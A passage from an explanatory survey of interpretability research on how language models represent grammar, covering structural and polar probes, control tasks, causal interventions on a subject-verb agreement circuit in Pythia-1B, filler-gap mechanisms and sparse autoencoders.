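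A model may also answer a question about grammar wrongly because it mishandles the question itself. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) argues that such failures can't prove that a model lacks a grammatical rule. GPT-4's low score in Norwegian might reflect a gap in its knowledge of grammar or difficulty with rating sentences, and researchers can't tell which without seeing its probabilities.

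## Reading grammar from internal activations

A model can produce the same probabilities and answers through quite different internal processes, so researchers examine its activations to find out whether it represents the structure of a sentence while processing it. A layer may produce thousands of numbers for every token, which is too many to interpret by eye, so they train probes to detect particular properties.

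### Training and testing a probe

Suppose we want to know whether the tenth layer of a model represents a noun's number (singular or plural). We run the model on a few thousand sentences in which linguists have marked each noun's number, and record the tenth layer's activations at each noun. We then train a linear probe on these activations, which takes a weighted sum of them and adds a constant. Gradient descent adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the result is usually positive for plurals and negative for singulars. The probe's weights form a direction, like the "plural" direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the three-number example. For a property with many values, such as part of speech, the probe computes one sum for each value and picks the largest.

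We then test the probe on new sentences. Repeating the procedure for every layer shows where the property is easiest to read.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison. If 70% of nouns are singular, a probe that always picks "singular" is right 70% of the time. Researchers therefore also train probes on vectors that should lack the property, such as the activations of an untrained network or input embeddings, which contain no information about the rest of the sentence.

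### The structural probe

A syntax tree relates all the words in a sentence, unlike number, which is a property of a single noun. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether activations contain whole trees. They used dependency trees, which link words to each other instead of grouping them into phrases. In "Keys open old doors", the verb "open" is the root of the tree. "Keys" and "doors" depend on it as its subject and object, and "old" depends on "doors". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "keys" and "old" are three links apart.

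The probe is a matrix B, which is a list of directions, one in each row. Multiplying a vector by B replaces it with its dot products with those directions. If h_i and h_j are the activations for words i and j, and d(i, j) is their distance in the tree, B should satisfy

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

where ‖…‖² is the squared length of a vector, the sum of the squares of its entries.

Here is an invented example in which activations have four numbers and B has the rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0):

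| Word | Activation h | Bh |
|---|---|---|
| keys | (1, 0, 0, 4) | (1, 0, 0) |
| open | (0, 0, 0, −2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| old | (−1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| doors | (−1, 1, 0, 5) | (0, 1, 0) |

For "keys" and "doors", the difference between the activations is (2, −1, 0, −1). Multiplying by B gives (1, −1, 0), which has a squared length of 2, the correct number of steps. The other pairs work in the same way:

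| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys, open | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| open, doors | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| old, doors | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| keys, doors | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| open, old | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| keys, old | 3 | 22 | 3 |

To recover the tree, we link the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that already has a path between them. After multiplication by B, this gives the three correct links. With the original distances, the same procedure links "keys" to "doors", "open" to "old" and "keys" to "old", which are all wrong. Those distances depend mostly on the fourth number, which might record whether a word names an object. Every row of B has a zero in the fourth place, so multiplying by B removes that number.

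The probe uses squared distances because they can match a tree exactly. Each link in the example has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, so the path from "keys" to "old" moves one unit in each of three directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the two words is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Ordinary distances fail to match many trees. If a verb has three dependents, each one step from the verb and two steps from the others, each dependent would have to lie directly opposite both of the others, which is impossible.

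Of course, a real B has to work for thousands of sentences at once. Hewitt and Manning trained it by gradient descent on about 40,000 parsed newspaper sentences, minimising

Σ_s (1/n_s²) Σ_{i,j} | d(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

where n_s is the number of words in sentence s. They tested it on new sentences by counting the share of links it recovered, ignoring their direction. Besides BERT, they probed ELMo, a recurrent language model.

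| Method | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next, without a probe | 48.9% |
| Probe of ELMo's input embeddings | 26.8% |
| Probe of an untrained recurrent layer on top of those embeddings | 59.8% |
| Probe of ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| Probe of BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained layer mixes information between words just as ELMo's first layer does, so the 17-point gap between them comes from training. Giving B more than 64 to 128 rows did not improve the trees, although each activation vector in BERT-large has 1,024 numbers.

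Distances don't show which word in a linked pair is the head. To find the head, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length of Bh matched each word's depth, the number of steps from the root. In the example, a single matrix happens to work for both distance and depth, since the squared lengths for "open", "keys", "doors" and "old" are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Using activations from BERT-large, the depth probe identified the root in 90.1% of sentences, compared with 64.4% using the untrained layer.

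Tree distance could also help with agreement. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article that accompanies the paper, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the text but four steps away in the tree, while "chef" is one step away. In four test sentences with increasing numbers of attractors, the probe still placed the subject close to the verb. It did so even when the verb had the wrong number, so BERT was probably not just pairing the verb with whichever noun matched it in number.

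### Recovering the type and direction of each link

The structural probe gives the same distances for "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the direction from one word's vector to the other's encodes their relation. In the example above, subtracting the transformed vector for "open" from the one for "keys" gives (1, 0, 0), and subtracting it from the one for "doors" gives (0, 1, 0). If the first direction always meant "subject" and the second always meant "object", a probe could identify which animal is chasing the other.

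Their polar probe is also a single matrix B, but it has an additional training goal. For any two links with differences s and s′, the cosine of the angle between Bs and Bs′ should be 1 if the links are of the same type and 0 if they are not. Training minimises the average of

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where t is 1 for links of the same type and 0 otherwise, together with the structural probe's error in distances. Averaging Bs over all the subject links in the training sentences then gives a "subject" direction, and the same works for every other type. A new link gets the type whose direction it matches best. Its sign identifies the head, because subtracting the two words in the opposite order reverses the vector.

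Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two links of the same type are better aligned than two links of different types. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74%, and a polar probe of an untrained model 50%, which is chance. The original activations scored 80% without any probe. The researchers attribute this score to the clustering of nouns, verbs and other word classes, because a word's class is a strong clue to its likely relations.

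Getting the whole tree right is harder. In layer 16, where the scores peaked, the polar probe found the correct link, type and direction together for 70.2% of words in BERT-large, 62.9% in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and 60.6% in Mistral 7B. It scored nearly twice as high as the structural probe on this measure and matched it on untyped links.

The directions were also consistent across sentences. The words in "The book fascinates my teacher" kept almost the same positions when the researchers inserted "that the boy besides the car reads" after "book". A feature such as "subject of" can therefore be a direction between two words rather than at one word.

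### Sounds, word meanings and syntax

The structural probe can search for any structure that defines distances. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) used it to look for three such structures in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*. For vowel sounds, the distance was the number of articulatory features, such as tongue position, on which two vowels differ. For nouns, it was the number of steps between them in WordNet, and for syntax, the number of steps between two words in the dependency tree. They used a separate matrix with 200 dimensions for each structure.

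The study probed text models and Wav2Vec 2.0, which learns from speech recordings by predicting masked stretches of sound. The scores are Spearman correlations between the true distances and the distances the probe predicts, taken from each model's best layer.

| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | Pythia, 1.4 billion weights | Llama 2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 0.75 | not tested | not tested |
| Nouns | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
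| Syntax | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Orhan and colleagues did not test the text models on vowels because those models process tokens rather than sounds or letters. In the speech model, a two-dimensional probe arranged the vowels much as phoneticians chart them by tongue position. An untrained speech model scored only about 0.2.

Some of the other scores for speech models are misleading. Models trained on French speech, music or environmental sounds did about as well on English nouns as the English model did. Orhan and colleagues attribute most of these scores to sound, since nouns that are close in WordNet, such as "dog" and "hunting dog", can also share a word. Those models also scored fairly well on syntax, because a chain linking each word to its neighbours partly matches the real tree. Only the English-trained models produced distances that fitted the tree better than they fitted this chain.

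Fitting the matrices separately does not guarantee that syntax and meaning occupy separate directions. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tested whether they do by removing one kind of information and checking whether the other remained. They used DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and about 2,000 short English sentences.

Each sentence had "twins" with the same sequence of word classes but an unrelated meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Averaging the activations of a sentence's twins cancels most of their meanings and leaves what they share, their syntax. To isolate meaning, the researchers averaged the activations of the sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed each average S from the sentence's vector X:

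X − (X·S / ‖S‖²) S

The result has a dot product of zero with S. Finally, they tried to recover the sequence of word classes with a linear probe. They also tried to pick out the sentence's English paraphrase from all the paraphrases by looking for the closest vectors. The table gives the results for the best layer.

| Removed from the sentence | Correct word-class sequence | Paraphrase among the closest three |
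|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Its meaning average | 85% | 66% |
| Its syntax average | 10% | 90% |
| Another sentence's meaning average | 85% | 83% |
| Another sentence's syntax average | 81% | 85% |

Removing syntax nearly destroyed the syntactic information but left the meaning intact, and removing meaning did not harm the syntax. The result was less symmetrical when Acevedo and colleagues compared which sentences were neighbours in activation space, where removing syntax made paraphrases noticeably less similar. They suggest that this removes information, such as a noun's position relative to the verb, that also matters for meaning. Together, the two averages accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the central layers, so much of what these vectors contain remains unexplained.

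### Which layers contain syntax and meaning

DeepSeek-V3's activations reflect syntax and meaning differently across layers. Acevedo and colleagues measured the similarity of activations for two sets of sentences on a scale from 0 (unrelated neighbours) to 1 (the same closest neighbours). Sentences with the same word classes scored above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers kept the tokens in order. Paraphrases, which differ in words and word order, had low similarity in the early layers. Their similarity was high in the central layers and stayed high until the last layer, where it fell.

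The high syntactic score in the first layers probably doesn't mean that the model has already parsed the sentence. Sentences with the same sequence of word classes can have different structures. In "She opened the box with a key", "with a key" belongs with the verb, but in "She opened the box with a lid", "with a lid" belongs with the noun. Acevedo and colleagues checked samples and found that most of their sequences went with a single structure. But a model could still get a high score from the class of each word alone, and its input embeddings already contain much of that information.

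Probes that recover links between words work best later in the network. Graichen and colleagues found 56 studies that reported which layers worked best for their syntactic probes, most often the middle ones. These studies usually describe syntactic information as stronger in those layers, not absent from the others, and they differ in which layers they call "middle". Layer 16, for instance, is halfway through Llama 2 but two thirds of the way through BERT-large.

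The review also found that probes recovered syntactic information in 85% of the 147 studies that used them, though researchers may be less likely to publish failures. The success rate was similar for all areas of grammar, including those in which models' behaviour is much less accurate. This suggests that probes do not measure how well a model knows a construction, since they should then have had more trouble with the constructions it gets wrong.

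### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe could learn the task from its training labels. For example, a part-of-speech probe might recognise the vector for "walk" and memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, even if the model itself has no category for verbs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 parts of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. "Walk" might always count as a preposition, for example. No linguistic knowledge can help with this task, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. These are results for the first layer of ELMo:

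| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but can memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. For predicting each word's head, the control task randomly assigned each word a rule to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real heads and 93.0% on the control task.

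Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

This comparison shows that accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this as an objection to control tasks. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on randomly assigned parts of speech. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite. Control tasks are still common, however, and researchers adapt them to other shortcuts. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions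 for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes models' reasoning rather than their grammar, assigns random labels by position in the text because its probes could exploit position.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between reading a property and learning the task. If the aim is to find out how much information activations R contain about a property T, they argued, the natural measure is mutual information:

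I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before we know the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average logarithmic loss cannot be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss is the minimum amount of information the activations contain about the property. For example, with four equally common word classes, H(T) is log 4, or 1.39 nats. If a simple probe has a loss of 0.30, the activations contain at least 1.09 nats of information about word class. If a more complex probe has a loss of 0.20, this minimum rises to 1.19. On this view, we should always use the probe with the lowest loss, however complex it is.

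BERT computes its activations only from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues also showed that the activations contain no less, provided that no two words in context get exactly the same vector. By this measure, every layer of BERT is as informative as the original text. The researchers therefore doubted whether probing for information makes sense as a way to study representations, and called for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

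They still used the measure to compare activations with embeddings that ignore context. BERT's activations gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech than these embeddings in only five of 11 languages, because most words are nearly unambiguous. The estimate for types of dependency link was higher in all 11, but by at most 12%. High accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that a model analyses sentences.

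Pimentel and colleagues' argument strongly supports simple probes if the question is how easily information can be extracted. A linear probe computes the same kind of weighted sum as a neuron, so when it succeeds, the model's later layers could use the information directly, which they could not do with the original text. A complex probe might perform computations that the model never does.

### Probe accuracy and grammatical behaviour

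If models use the trees that probes find, models with more accurate trees should make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) on 32 models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained the structural probe and two other syntactic probes on each model, applied them to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, and compared the accuracy of the trees with the model's accuracy on the minimal pairs.

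None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. The structural probe explained about 5% of the differences between models. It did no better on subject-verb agreement, where the tree should matter most. It did predict accuracy on pairs such as "themselves" and "herself". But a control probe, trained to recover similarities in word meaning, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, even though the two should be unrelated. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat such isolated correlations as probably spurious.

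An average over all the links in a sentence might hide the result for the one that matters, so the researchers checked only the critical link, such as the one between subject and verb, in four difficult sets of pairs. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's success on this link matched the model's success on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time, about as often as two coin flips match.

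With only 32 models, the comparison could miss a modest relationship. The probes were also all linear, and each read a single layer. A model might choose verb forms using a grammatical number feature copied from the subject, without using anything like a complete syntax tree. But the results rule out using a probe's score as a substitute for testing the model's behaviour.

### What a successful probe establishes

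When a simple probe succeeds on new sentences but fails on an untrained network, training has made the property easy to read from the activations. The model has then learned the rule in the second of the three senses. There is good evidence that many models have learned dependency trees in this sense, at least approximately and in English.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model organises sentences exactly as linguists do. The probe is trained to find the trees in its training labels, and linguists disagree about how to draw some of them. Trees from another theory might be just as easy to recover. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest comparing trees from different theories to see which theory fits a model best. They also point out that only a probe trained without labels could discover structures nobody expected.

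A probe can also fail when the information is present. Suppose one activation is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and another does the same for the verb. The subject and verb agree at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and disagree at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No weighted sum separates the first two points from the others, so a linear probe for agreement would fail, although a small network with one hidden layer could detect it.

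A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. In the three-number example, "plural" lay along (0.6, 0.8, 0). A probe could identify plurals perfectly from this direction even if every later neuron and attention head read only directions perpendicular to it, such as (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The direction would then have no effect on the verb. Testing whether the model uses the direction requires an intervention.

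## Changing internal features to see what grammar depends on

An intervention changes some of a model's activations while it processes a sentence, and the later layers then use the altered values. If the model's choice of verb changes as predicted, the altered activations helped cause that choice.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers usually start with a minimal pair of contexts, such as "The key to the cabinet" (the base) and "The keys to the cabinet" (the source). They record the model's activations for both, then run the model on the base again and replace some of its activations. Using the average of those activations over many sentences removes the information about this subject's number, while using the values from the source replaces "singular" with "plural".

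Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured the effects of both replacements with the agreement gap, G. For the example above, it is

G = log [P(is) / P(are)]

A positive gap means that the model prefers the verb that is correct for the base. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when averages replace the activations of the chosen components:

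necessity = (G_base − G_average) / G_base

Sufficiency compares the effect of swapping in the source activations with the effect of changing the subject itself:

sufficiency = (G_base − G_swap) / (G_base − G_source)

Yao and colleagues applied these measures to a small circuit in Pythia-1B, a public transformer with about a billion weights. In their test sentences, G_base averaged 3.48, so the correct verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. When they replaced the circuit's activations with averages, the gap fell to 0.76, or about 2 to 1. The circuit's necessity is therefore (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%.

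Swapping in the source activations moved the gap from 3.48 to −2.29, making the originally wrong verb about ten times as probable as the other. Changing the subject itself would have moved the gap to −3.48, so the sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%. "Sufficient" here means that changing these components is enough to change the verb while the rest of the model still processes the base, not that the components could choose a verb without the rest of the model.

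### Number units in a recurrent network

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues used a simpler intervention in an earlier study, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). They took the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia, set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured how well the network still handled agreement.

Removing either of two units had an unusually large effect. Without the first, accuracy on sentences such as "The boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about the level of guessing. Without the second, accuracy on sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. The first unit mattered only for plural subjects and the second only for singular ones. Each stored the subject's number, kept it almost unchanged while the network processed the intervening noun,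 and passed it on when the verb was due.

A third unit, strongly connected to the two number units, tracked the structure of the sentence. Its activity reflected whether a phrase still separated the subject from its verb. According to a follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), such units could control when the number units store and release information.

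Removing either number unit had little effect on the network's performance on simple sentences such as "The boy greets the guy". For these, the network could use a separate group of units that recorded the number of the most recent noun. It therefore had two ways to choose the correct verb form, only one of which was sensitive to sentence structure.

### The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B

Yao and colleagues used 400 minimal pairs, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", to search for a circuit, then tested the circuit on 192 other pairs. Pythia-1B has only 128 attention heads, so they could measure the necessity and sufficiency of each one. But its roughly 131,000 neurons were too many to test in the same way.

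They therefore shortlisted neurons with a method from *RelP* (2025). It multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the agreement gap, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the gap. They added a few neurons by hand, based on an earlier analysis, and then removed the three candidates that mattered least. This left 18 neurons and one head, in layers numbered from 0 to 15:

| Position | Components | What they do |
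|---|---|---|
| Subject ("guard") | 10 neurons in layers 1–12 | Detect plural nouns and strengthen the plural signal |
| From the subject to the last word before the verb | 1 attention head in layer 13 | Carries the subject's number |
| Last word before the verb ("doctors") | 8 neurons in layers 14–15 | Raise or lower the probabilities of singular and plural verbs |

The ten neurons at the subject respond to plurals in general. When Yao and colleagues tested them on 447 pairs of nouns, the most active one had an average activation of 3.55 for plural nouns, −0.11 for singular nouns and −0.09 for words that weren't nouns. These neurons represent a singular subject only by the absence of a plural signal.

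Three of the eight neurons before the verb favour the correct form. One is active after plural subjects, when it promotes "are", "were" and "have", and the other two are active after singular subjects. The remaining five work against the correct form, and replacing their activations with averages widened the agreement gap by about 25%. Yao and colleagues don't explain why training produced them.

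The attention head's output consists of 256 numbers, but the subject's number occupies a single direction among them. To find it, the researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that swaps activations along one direction and leaves everything else alone. If b is the base activation, s is the source activation and a is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

b + (s·a − b·a) a

In the earlier three-number example, "keys" has a value of 1 along the "plural" direction and "cabinet" has a value of −1. If "keys" is b and "cabinet" is s, the formula subtracts twice that direction from "keys". This makes "keys" singular, whereas swapping the whole vector would replace it with "cabinet".

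Gradient descent finds the direction a while the model's own weights stay fixed. A probe's direction only has to predict a label, but this one has to change the model's next word when researchers swap activations along it. The results for the head were:

| Part of the head's output | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| The single learned direction | 71% | 71% |
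| The other 255 dimensions | −4.5% | −3.3% |

The learned direction accounts for the head's entire effect on agreement. The negative values mean that changing the other 255 dimensions slightly strengthened the preference for the correct verb.

### Testing the circuit on other sentences

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using a single sentence pattern, so they also tested it on other patterns and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia.

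| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject's action | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause about another person's action | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

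The circuit's activations from the first type of relative clause also worked when inserted into sentences with a prepositional phrase, giving a sufficiency of 97%. The circuit therefore represents the subject's number in much the same way across different structures.

The circuit also worked with nouns and verbs that the researchers had not used to find it. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms. This is good evidence that the circuit isn't specific to the original 16 nouns. But the model had probably processed the new words many times in training, so the result doesn't show what the circuit would do with an invented noun.

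Adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", caused a clear failure. Sufficiency fell to 42%, and the model still slightly preferred the original verb after the swap. Yao and colleagues suggest that the final eight neurons may work only directly after a noun phrase. If so, Pythia-1B must use other neurons to choose a verb after an adverb.

The researchers made several judgement calls in choosing the components, and they don't claim to have found the smallest or most effective circuit. The choice was not entirely arbitrary, though, since all 18 neurons were among the 35 highest-ranked candidates under three scoring methods. Intervening on the head together with every neuron in the same layers and positions, more than 100,000 in total, raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%.

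The researchers also left layer 0 out of the circuit, because averaging its neurons at the subject badly damaged the model's predictions. They suspect that this layer constructs the number feature, which the circuit then carries to the verb.

### How the circuit changed during training

Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, which lasted 143,000 steps. Yao and colleagues used them to track subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten copies of a smaller model, Pythia-410M, that started from different random weights. They counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both its singular and its plural subject.

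At step 512, every model still preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject. The ten smaller models had learned agreement by step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, when their median accuracy was 96.9%. By the end of training, it had fallen to 91.7%. Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8% over the same period.

Much more changed internally. The next table shows how many neurons at the subject it took to reach at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency in Pythia-1B. It also gives the most important head, with the lower of its necessity and sufficiency in brackets.

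| Step | Neurons needed at the subject | Most important head |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 (49%) |
| 5,000 | 83 | Layer 15, head 7 (51%) |
| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 (43%) |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 (41%) |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 (55%) |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 (67%) |

The smaller models followed a similar course. In the eight that trained smoothly, the number of neurons fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. The other two had sudden increases in prediction loss, and their circuits grew again at the same points. The most important head changed in six of the ten models, and the set of the three most important heads changed in all of them.

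In Pythia-1B, many of the same neurons stayed important during training, but the heads they worked through changed. To find out which head a neuron worked through, the researchers changed the neuron's activation while holding one head's input from that position fixed, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. Early in training, the neurons worked mainly through the head in layer 15, but later most worked through the one in layer 13.

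Yao and colleagues suggest that the large early circuit acts as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one, but they haven't tested this. Their results show that the mechanism can change while accuracy stays steady. They also show that models trained in the same way can use heads in different places for the same grammatical task, so researchers can't rely on a circuit found in one model to locate the relevant heads in another.

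### Questions and other displaced words

Besides agreement, a model has to track other relations over a distance. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call the displaced word a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap. The sentence can end after "liked" because of the filler. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it still needs an object such as "him".

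Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether a model processes all filler-gap constructions in the same way. They studied seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses ("The boy who the man liked was...") and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"), in three Pythia models. For each construction, they used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the model's activations that controlled whether it predicted a gap. They then swapped activations along this direction in the other constructions. For example, a direction found with embedded questions could make a model predict a gap after "It was clear that the man liked", which normally needs an object.

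The directions transferred between constructions much better than to two control tasks. One was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words. The other compared verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, which involves the same choice between a full stop and "him". The second control makes it unlikely that the learned directions simply raised the probability of a full stop.

The shared mechanism was only partly general. Transfer was stronger when both fillers referred to people or both to things, and it did not seem to extend across clause boundaries. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, found similar limits in a model trained on about 100 million words. Their results suggest that the model had begun to use the same mechanism for common questions ("What did the student read?") and rare sentences such as "The book, the author read", but that the effect depended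 on the particular words and constructions.

Grammar also prevents some fillers from linking to a gap. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong to most English speakers, but "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine, although both take an object out of one half of a phrase joined by "and". In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) used 33 such verb phrases whose corresponding questions people had already rated. In 25 models, the strength of the link between filler and gap correlated with these ratings, with coefficients of 0.54 to 0.80.

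In three of the models, including GPT-2, they then found the directions that control gaps in ordinary embedded questions and applied them to the phrases joined by "and". The interventions worked well where the models accepted the displaced object and less well elsewhere. This suggests that the models process these sentences with the same mechanism as ordinary questions, but partly block it in the unacceptable ones.

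Boguraev and Mahowald also found directions that controlled the blocking. Swapping activations along them made the models predict a gap in sentences where they normally would not, including sentences with verb phrases that had not been used to find the directions. The researchers compared these directions with the activations for a large collection of other text and found a possible reason for the difference. The models seemed to represent "and" differently when it relates two events, as in "looked down and saw", than when it just lists them. The researchers suggest testing whether people make the same distinction.

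### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods require researchers to decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for features without labels. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated properties, as we would expect if a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The autoencoder tries to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

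x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is the direction of a feature, fᵢ is how active the feature is, b is a constant vector, and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises

‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, so most values of f are zero for any given word. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

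Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions: "plural" along (1, 0), "past tense" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "female" along (−0.5, −0.87). An activation of (−1, 1.74) has dot products of about −1, 2 and −1 with these directions. Replacing the negative values with zero leaves only "past tense", with a value of 2, and multiplying its direction by 2 restores the original activation. We might have concluded that the word was singular if we had looked only at the dot product with "plural".

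Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-70M, a small model whose activation vectors have 512 numbers. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, 64 times the length of those vectors. They then estimated each feature's effect on subject-verb agreement and kept the features with the largest effects as a circuit.

To test a circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of that preference, while it took about 1,500 individual neurons to preserve half. People also rated the features as easier to interpret than the neurons.

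Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair to neurons. Their circuits included some of the errors ε, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. Each error is a whole vector and can contain a lot of information that the dictionary missed. When the researchers removed the errors from the main vector at each position, the model's performance dropped sharply. Later work cited by Yao and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

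Marks and colleagues also inspected a circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". It contained two pathways. In one, features detected whether the subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs. In the other, features that detected the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase helped move that information to the end of the relative clause. The circuit for prepositional phrases overlapped heavily with this one, so the model handled the two structures in mostly the same way. But to keep the circuit small enough to read, the researchers kept only 86 components, which preserved just 21% of the model's preference for the matching verb and so left most of the behaviour unexplained.

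### Grammatical features shared across languages

A model trained on several languages could learn a separate feature for grammatical number in each language, or one that works for all. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) compared subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. In both languages, the same attention head carried the subject's number to the last position before the verb, mainly along one direction. A neuron in the same layer responded to this signal, promoting plural verbs when its activation was positive and singular verbs when it was negative.

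The researchers then added the direction they had found with English sentences to the head's output for Spanish sentences with singular subjects, and the model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction for sentences with plural subjects made the model switch to singular verbs. The model's other top predictions hardly changed. The researchers found a similar head in two other Gemma models, but they reported the same test for only one of them, and there the switch was complete only for plural subjects.

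*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 languages with sparse autoencoders. The researchers studied the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, which learned mostly from English text, and Aya 23, which its developers trained for all 23 languages. They trained probes for properties such as number, gender and tense in each language, then identified the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe. For some properties, languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

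Removing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of Llama 3's probes to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. These results show what the probes depend on, which may differ from what the model uses when it writes. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore changed single features while Llama 3 translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. These changes often altered the tense, gender or number of the translation, usually without affecting the other properties.

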